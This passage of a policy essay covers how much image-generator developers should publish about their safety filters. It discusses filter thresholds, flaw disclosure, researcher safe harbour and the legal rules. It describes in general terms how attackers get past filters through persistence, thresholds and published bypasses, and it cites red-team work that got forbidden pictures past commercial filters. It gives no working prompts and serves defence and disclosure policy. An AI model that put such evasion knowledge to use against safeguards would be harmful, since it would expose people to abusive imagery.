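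How easily society can defend itself depends on where the model runs. A host can add a filter to its tools or remove the worst of them, so the teenager's case is fairly tractable. New filters can't stop an offender who has downloaded a model. This reasoning mainly assumes that people who can't find a free tool would give up or pay. A teenager acting on impulse seems quite likely to give up, but that is a guess researchers could test.

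### The marginal risk of documentation

Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for released weights, but the same subtraction works for published safety measures. The harm that documentation adds is the harm with both the model and its documentation available, minus the harm with only the model available. Here is another invented example, in abusive pictures per month:

| | Safety measures undocumented | Safety measures documented |
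|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 400 | 420 |
| Open model | 1,000 | 1,005 |

Releasing the weights adds 600 pictures if the safety measures are undocumented. Documenting them adds 20 pictures for the closed model and 5 for the open one. The open model's increase is smaller because many of its users can remove the filter and don't need a description of it. The example leaves out any pictures that documentation would prevent by helping downstream developers choose better filters. If documentation prevented more than 5, the open model would do less harm with it than without it.

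Someone who compared only an undocumented closed model with a documented open one would find a difference of 605 pictures and might attribute it to "openness". Real comparisons carry the same risk, because developers who release weights also tend to publish more. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which developers of major open models were generally more transparent than those of closed models. If open models turned out to cause more harm than closed ones, that alone would not show whether the weights or the documentation caused the difference.

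The cases above suggest that documentation contributes little to misuse, because plain requests, missing filters and downloaded weights explain them without it, but they can't show that it contributes nothing. A company that runs an open model behind its own filter could measure the effect more directly, since it has records of what users asked for and what the filter blocked. It could publish a description of the filter, change nothing else, and check whether more forbidden pictures got through the next month.

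## How much to publish, to whom and when

A company that wants to measure how publishing a description of its filter affects the filter must first decide what to include. The options range from one sentence about the filter's purpose to a complete copy of the filter, and each helps different people.

### Seven levels of documentation

The table applies seven levels of documentation to Stable Diffusion's filter, which compared each finished picture with 17 hidden concepts.

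| What the developer publishes | Example from the filter | What a downstream developer gains | What a researcher gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and coverage | It checks for nudity and sex, but not violence | Knows which other filters to add | Can tell a fault from a gap | Little that a few attempts wouldn't show |
| Known limits | It often misses nudity in busy scenes | Knows what to check by other means | Can start from known problems | A hint about where to look |
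| Test results | The share of sexual pictures it misses and of harmless ones it blocks | Can estimate errors and compare filters | Can check the figures | An idea of how many attempts to expect |
| Algorithm and thresholds | Similarity to stored vectors, with limits from 0.18 to 0.22 | Can make the filter stricter or looser | Can explain its errors | On a hosted service, a score to stay below |
| Blocked concepts | The 17 words and phrases | Can adapt the list | Can look for bias and censorship | Little, because the words are easy to guess |
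| The classifier itself | The downloadable filter | Can test it on the product's own pictures | Can run as many tests as needed | Can practise unseen |
| Working bypasses | Prompts whose explicit results get through | Can check whether the product is vulnerable | Can repeat the experiment | A finished attack |

A developer can publish some details of a safety measure without the others. Stable Diffusion's developers made a poor choice of what to publish about their safety filter. They released the algorithm, the thresholds and the classifier, which attackers can practise on, but left out the filter's purpose, its limits, its test results and the concepts it blocks, which a company building a product would have looked for first.

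A filter's purpose and known limits are nearly always worth publishing. A limit such as "often misses nudity in busy scenes" gives attackers a hint, but the developer can name the kind of picture the filter misses without explaining how to prompt for it. If the model is downloaded, the hint doesn't help attackers, because they can delete the filter.

Test results help a downstream developer work out what else a product needs. Suppose a filter misses 1 per cent of forbidden pictures and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

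1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of getting past the filter at least once is about 5 per cent for 5 attempts and 63 per cent for 100. An app that lets people try all day therefore needs a limit on blocked attempts as well as a filter. An attacker can also conclude from the figures that persistence helps, but most attackers would have guessed that. Real users learn from each refusal, so their chances are probably better than these figures suggest.

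The form of the results matters too. Black Forest Labs reports that its five open FLUX.2 models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open models, in tests with about 3,800 prompts. That could mean roughly 5 per cent against 50, or 0.1 per cent against 1, and a company choosing a model for a children's app needs to know which. Black Forest Labs disclosed its test methods better. It describes the attacks in general terms, such as requests that hide their purpose in indirect language or ask the model to undress somebody in an uploaded photo, so other testers can cover the same ground without the report giving anyone a prompt to copy.

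Thresholds are harder to judge because developers use them both to check finished pictures and to select training pictures. The operator of a closed service has a reason to keep the threshold for finished pictures private, since users who know it can try to make pictures that just pass. Publishing the threshold for training pictures doesn't help users in this way, because the selection is over before anyone types a prompt.

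Developers rarely give details of their training data and usually don't disclose the thresholds they use to filter it, so researchers have to guess. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) trained a faster version of FLUX.1 [dev], an older Black Forest Labs model. To keep explicit pictures out of its own training data, it chose a cut-off of 0.2 on LAION's scale from 0 to 1, which kept over 90 per cent of the pictures. The choice seems sensible, but nobody outside Black Forest Labs can tell whether it was stricter or looser than the cut-off used for the original model.

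Whether to publish a list of blocked concepts depends on what is on it. Stable Diffusion's developers could have put their 17 crude phrases on a separate page with a warning, which would have protected readers without hiding anything. A list of code words that offenders use to ask for CSAM is riskier to publish, because it would show them which words to drop. *Position* recommends that companies share the prompts offenders use through programmes limited to trusted organisations.

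An operator who relies on a private classifier should think carefully before releasing a copy. OpenAI published a card for its CSAM classifier but restricted access to the classifier itself, which is a good compromise. Anyone who finds a working bypass should share it only with those who can fix the problem until it is fixed.

### Five proposals, tested on open and closed models

Rando and colleagues made five proposals for future releases, whether open or closed: open documentation, a public record of known failures, a contact for people who find new ones, staged release, and safety built in from the training data onward. Some suit one kind of release much better than the other.

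Documentation suits both open and closed release, but the developer of an open model has more trouble getting it to the people who need it. Nvidia, for example, distributes Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [klein] 4B to its own customers. Nvidia's *flux.2-klein-4b* page advises them to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and links to Black Forest Labs' account of its safety measures. A link is better than a copy because customers who follow it will see any corrections Black Forest Labs makes.

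The public record of failures would work like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of publicly known software flaws managed by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. An entry for Stable Diffusion's filter could list the affected version, the gap (the filter doesn't detect violence) and the recommended fix (a separate filter for violence). With that entry, the maker of a children's app could have found the gap quickly.

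The operator of a closed model can fix a failure before publishing an entry about it, which then gives attackers almost no help. An entry about an open model stays useful to attackers for as long as people run old copies. But a public notice may be the only way to reach every company that uses the model. The best compromise is probably to describe the kind of picture that gets through and what to do about it, but leave out the prompt.

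Some failures are hard to catalogue. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to specific lines of code, but a filter that misses 10 per cent of sexual pictures may have no single fault to list. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) observes that evaluating the impact of machine learning flaws is complex and has no precedent in the existing disclosure system. A catalogue would therefore work best for failures with a recognisable pattern, such as a subject that the filter misses entirely.

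A contact for reporting failures costs a developer very little and makes sense for any model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* model card gives an email address for safety matters. Someone has to read the messages, and people have to know that the address exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers were unaware of the channels for reporting flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic.

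Staged release means giving a model to a small group before giving it to everyone. The operator of a closed model can do this at any time and can go back a stage if something goes wrong. The developer of an open model can do this only once, because nobody can recall the weights after the last stage. Stability AI's short stage for researchers did little to test the filter, because the filter came only three days before the stage ended.

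Black Forest Labs offers a more convincing version. Before each of its five open FLUX.2 releases, outside testers at Cinder examined early, intermediate and final versions of the model. For FLUX.2 [dev], Cinder's last round used about 2,800 prompts and compared the model with rival open models. Based on these findings, Black Forest Labs approved the release of both the weights and a related closed model, FLUX.2 [pro]. A more cautious developer could offer a model only as a hosted service for a few months, study what people try to do with it, and then release the weights.

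The proposal to start with the training data matters most for open models, because careful selection still has an effect after a user has deleted every filter. Thorough selection is hard, though, because a model can combine things that appeared only separately in its training data.

*Position* illustrates this with harmless features. The researchers trained small models on photographs of celebrities who were either blonde or wearing glasses, but never both. About 0.1 per cent of the generated pictures showed a blonde person in glasses when the training data included 750 pictures of people in glasses, and 1.5 per cent did when it included 1,000.

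A user who actively tries to combine two features does much better. In a related test with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards one feature for the first steps of generation and the other for the rest. With only 64 pictures of glasses in the training data, 9 per cent of the results combined the features, and with 250 pictures 27 per cent did. *Position* also mentions Cretu and colleagues, who found that a model could still draw children in glasses after they had removed 94 per cent of the pictures of children.

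These were small models, and glasses are a simpler subject than nudity, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial generator. But they suggest that removing most of the pornography from the training data may not be enough. A closed service can catch some of the remaining failures with its filters. The developer of an open model can't count on filters, and so has more reason to clean the data thoroughly and to publish how thoroughly it was cleaned.

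### Telling the developer first

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines coordinated disclosure for software as reporting a flaw to the vendor and telling the public only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. The finder sends the vendor the details needed to reproduce the problem, the two agree on a publication date, the vendor prepares a fix, and the finder then publishes. The date protects both the finder and the public, because without one the vendor could delay the fix indefinitely and keep the flaw quiet.

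Reporting flaws to the companies that run image generators has already worked in a few cases. In *SurrogatePrompt*, Ba, Cheng and colleagues (2023) got forbidden pictures past the filters of Midjourney and of DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted service. They reported the problem to Midjourney on 31 August 2023 and to Stability AI on 25 March 2024, and printed both companies' replies in an appendix.

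Midjourney thanked the researchers and wrote that it had taken the results "under advisement". Stability AI wrote that the prompts and examples had helped its staff reproduce the problem quickly, and that they would release a fix soon. Both companies agreed to publication. Ba and colleagues report that later versions of both services greatly reduced the risk from the specific prompts in the paper.

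The letters show that a company can welcome such reports, and in its letter Stability AI explains why the developer needs the working prompts. The letters are weaker evidence that the filters improved in general, because a company can block the prompts in a paper without stopping the method the researchers found for getting past filters. An independent test with new prompts would have shown whether the filters had improved beyond those prompts.

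The fix to DreamStudio also protected only that service, because Stability AI ran an open model there behind its own filters, and anyone who had downloaded the same model could use it without them. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model has more people to tell, including those who host it online and the companies that have built products on it.

Reporting a flaw to several organisations takes a lot of work. Longpre and Zhu's team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight passed reports on to other organisations or coordinated with them. The team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw.

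The team built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A person fills in one form with six required fields and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report. The website keeps no copy by default. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. A tag for an open image model could alert hosts and app makers unknown to the developer.

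Longpre and Zhu's team acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place would attract attackers. The more organisations receive a working bypass, the more likely it is to leak. It would make sense to send the prompt itself only to those who can repair the filter, and a general description to the other organisations.

FLARE-AI handles CSAM separately. One of the first questions on its form is whether the report involves such material. If it does, the form lists where to report it and accepts nothing further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Few of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this, so a well-meaning researcher could easily break the law by attaching a picture.

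Researchers usually wait about 90 days before publishing a software flaw, but a fixed period makes less sense when no fix can reach the affected copies. Carlini and his co-authors chose not to wait with Glaze for this reason. With an open image model, the main reason to wait is to give hosts and app makers time to add a filter. A few weeks may be enough, and a longer delay leaves other companies relying on a protection that doesn't work.

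*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training pictures affect image generators, used a similar arrangement for test results. Before publication, the researchers told the developers of each model they discuss how often it produced unsafe pictures, so that the developers could check the findings and make changes. The researchers then released their own trained models, the pictures they had generated and their safety ratings of widely used image collections. The study excludes CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery, partly because the researchers could not legally train or test models on them.

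### Access for researchers

Closed services usually forbid the images that testers need to try to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its generator copied existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees and could not easily open a new account, because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

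Much of this evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues. They call the sample imperfect and note that it leaves out people who never started such research for fear of the consequences. That omission probably makes the problem look smaller than it is.

Researchers have asked companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow published rules. Testers would have to stay within the agreed systems, respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, and under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

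Under the other commitment, a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise the accounts of testers who follow the rules. It would offer an appeal and restore any account it had penalised by mistake. Independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance and give them access through a traceable key. The university would answer for any misuse, and the company would no longer decide alone who may examine its product.

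One objection is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors reply that the legal protection depends on what people do, which a court can check afterwards. Someone who makes intimate pictures of a classmate and reports nothing has broken the rules, whatever they call themselves. This answers the objection well for lawsuits but less completely for account bans, because an operator must decide whether to block someone while the requests are still coming in. Approving researchers in advance would help, though the proposal concedes that a company could still choose only friendly universities.

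After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though it was not entirely clear which activities this covered. Other companies' promises covered only research on traditional security problems, such as account break-ins. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their promises much less reassuring.

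Open models avoid most of the trouble with accounts. Researchers liked to test Meta's Llama 2 because they could download and run it without risking a suspension. Some open models still require registration. To download FLUX.2 [dev], people must share their contact details and accept the licence, but Black Forest Labs does not appear to vet applicants. Hugging Face's page for the model showed over 320,000 downloads in a month. Such registration may help a developer send out safety notices, but it won't keep attackers away.

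No company can promise protection from criminal law, which seriously hinders the testing of image generators. In the United States it is illegal to generate CSAM on purpose, even for a test. According to *Position*, hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children are allowed to hold abuse images but not to test whether a generator can produce them. The police are allowed to run such tests but may lack the money or expertise. Developers therefore test harmless substitutes or skip the test.

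Black Forest Labs nevertheless reports that Cinder tested the FLUX.2 models for potential CSAM and that human reviewers judged the images. A public account of how an outside firm can do this lawfully would help other developers, perhaps more than another claim about resilience. *Position* proposes that legislators create a secure way for vetted institutions to run such tests, with strict rules to prevent leaks.

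### What recent model cards contain

*Position* also checked whether 14 widely used image and video generators had public model or system cards. Nine did, and the five without one were all closed. Three cards reported an evaluation of sexual content in general, and only two, for OpenAI's Sora video models, reported one for CSAM. All four open models had a card, but none of these covered either subject.

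These findings cover only what companies document. A company may test for CSAM without publishing that it does, and *Position* warns readers not to treat missing documentation as missing protection. But a downstream developer often can't tell the two apart, and has to either assume there is no protection or hope there is.

The table below combines that audit's entries for SDXL, Imagen 4 and Midjourney with the cards for FLUX.2 [dev], Qwen-Image and ChatGPT Images 2.5.

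| Model and developer | Weights | Tests for sexual content or CSAM in the public card | Results in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs | Open | Yes, for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery | "High resilience", without a rate |
| Qwen-Image, Alibaba | Open | None | None |
| SDXL, Stability AI | Open | None | None on these subjects |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI | Closed | Yes, for sexual content among other categories | A failure rate for each category |
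| Imagen 4, Google | Closed | None | None on these subjects |
| Midjourney | Closed | No card | No card |

The table shows that whether a model's weights are released is a poor predictor of how informative its documentation is. The most and least informative entries are both closed models, and the open ones differ almost as much. SDXL and Imagen 4 are not their developers' newest models, so the table does not show what Stability AI and Google publish now.

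The FLUX.2 [dev] card covers the model's history from data filtering to monitoring after release. It names Hive and Microsoft as suppliers of filters for the company's hosted service. The company may also contact known users at random to check that they run filters or review pictures by hand, as the licence requires. These checks make the requirement a little easier to enforce, although they can't cover users the company doesn't know about.

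Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.2 improves on the one for FLUX.1, the previous generation, in which *Position* found nothing about children, sexual content or CSAM. The new card still has large gaps. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2. A downstream developer can learn from the card what the company did, but not how well it worked.

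The model card by Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, describes how well Qwen-Image draws Chinese text, changes styles and edits people's poses. It includes sample code and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but nothing about risks, filters or safety testing. Alibaba may have taken precautions that the card leaves out. Even one sentence such as "this model comes without a safety filter" would have helped a small company plan.

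OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 includes failure rates, but outsiders can't repeat the company's tests. A card that combined OpenAI's rates with Black Forest Labs' description of its outside testing would be better than either company's card, and wouldn't have to include any thresholds or prompts.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can include large image generators. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public.

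Open models are partly exempt. If the licence is free and open-source and the weights are public, the provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or inform downstream companies. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Basdevant and colleagues note that the Act defines this category by a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

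The exemption makes sense for facts anyone can find in the released files, such as the model's architecture, but less so for safety measures. Stable Diffusion's filter was in the public files, and companies still could not tell what it covered. The law waives the duty to inform downstream companies for the very models whose developers often can't contact those companies privately.

The exemption also depends on the type of licence. Qwen-Image's permissive licence probably qualifies, while the non-commercial licence of FLUX.2 [dev] probably doesn't. If so, the developer of FLUX.2 [dev] must provide more information than the developer of Qwen-Image, even though it already publishes more.

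The training summary could still help with safety. *Position* recommends that legislators require developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for CSAM, and cites documents from the European Commission and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, as examples. Such a disclosure gives an attacker very little useful information and would have been useful to everyone who trained a model on LAION-5B.

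From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM. The ban puts pressure on providers to adopt safety measures, but does not necessarily require them to publish those measures. Many general-purpose generators can produce such images even though they weren't built to, so a provider's position will probably depend on what it did to prevent this. A provider that has tested its filters and kept the results will find it easier to defend itself than one that has only written a policy.

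Open and closed providers would have different evidence to offer. The operator of a closed service can produce records of blocked requests and prove that its filter was running on a given day. The developer of an open model can document the training data, the safety training and the tests before release, but has no records of how people used the model afterwards. A company that hosts an open model would need its own evidence, because the developer's tests don't show whether the host left the filter on.

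The United States has no comparable federal duty to document general-purpose models. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with the publication of intimate pictures, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It helps victims after someone has shared a picture, but it doesn't require model makers to tell downstream developers what a filter covers.

Some American states go further. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Such a summary can be general. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, last revised in June 2026, lists kinds of sources rather than individual pictures, as does the company's summary for FLUX 3.

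In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test AI models for their ability to produce CSAM. Nobody may legally run such tests now, so developers can't publish the results, however thorough their documentation is.

*Position* warns that narrow disclosure rules can soon go out of date, because they name techniques that developers stop using, and that broad ones can let companies answer with vague assurances. Legislators could avoid much of this by asking which subjects a safety measure covers, how often it fails, who tested it and where to report a problem. Those questions would have suited Stable Diffusion's filter in 2022 and still suit models that work quite differently.
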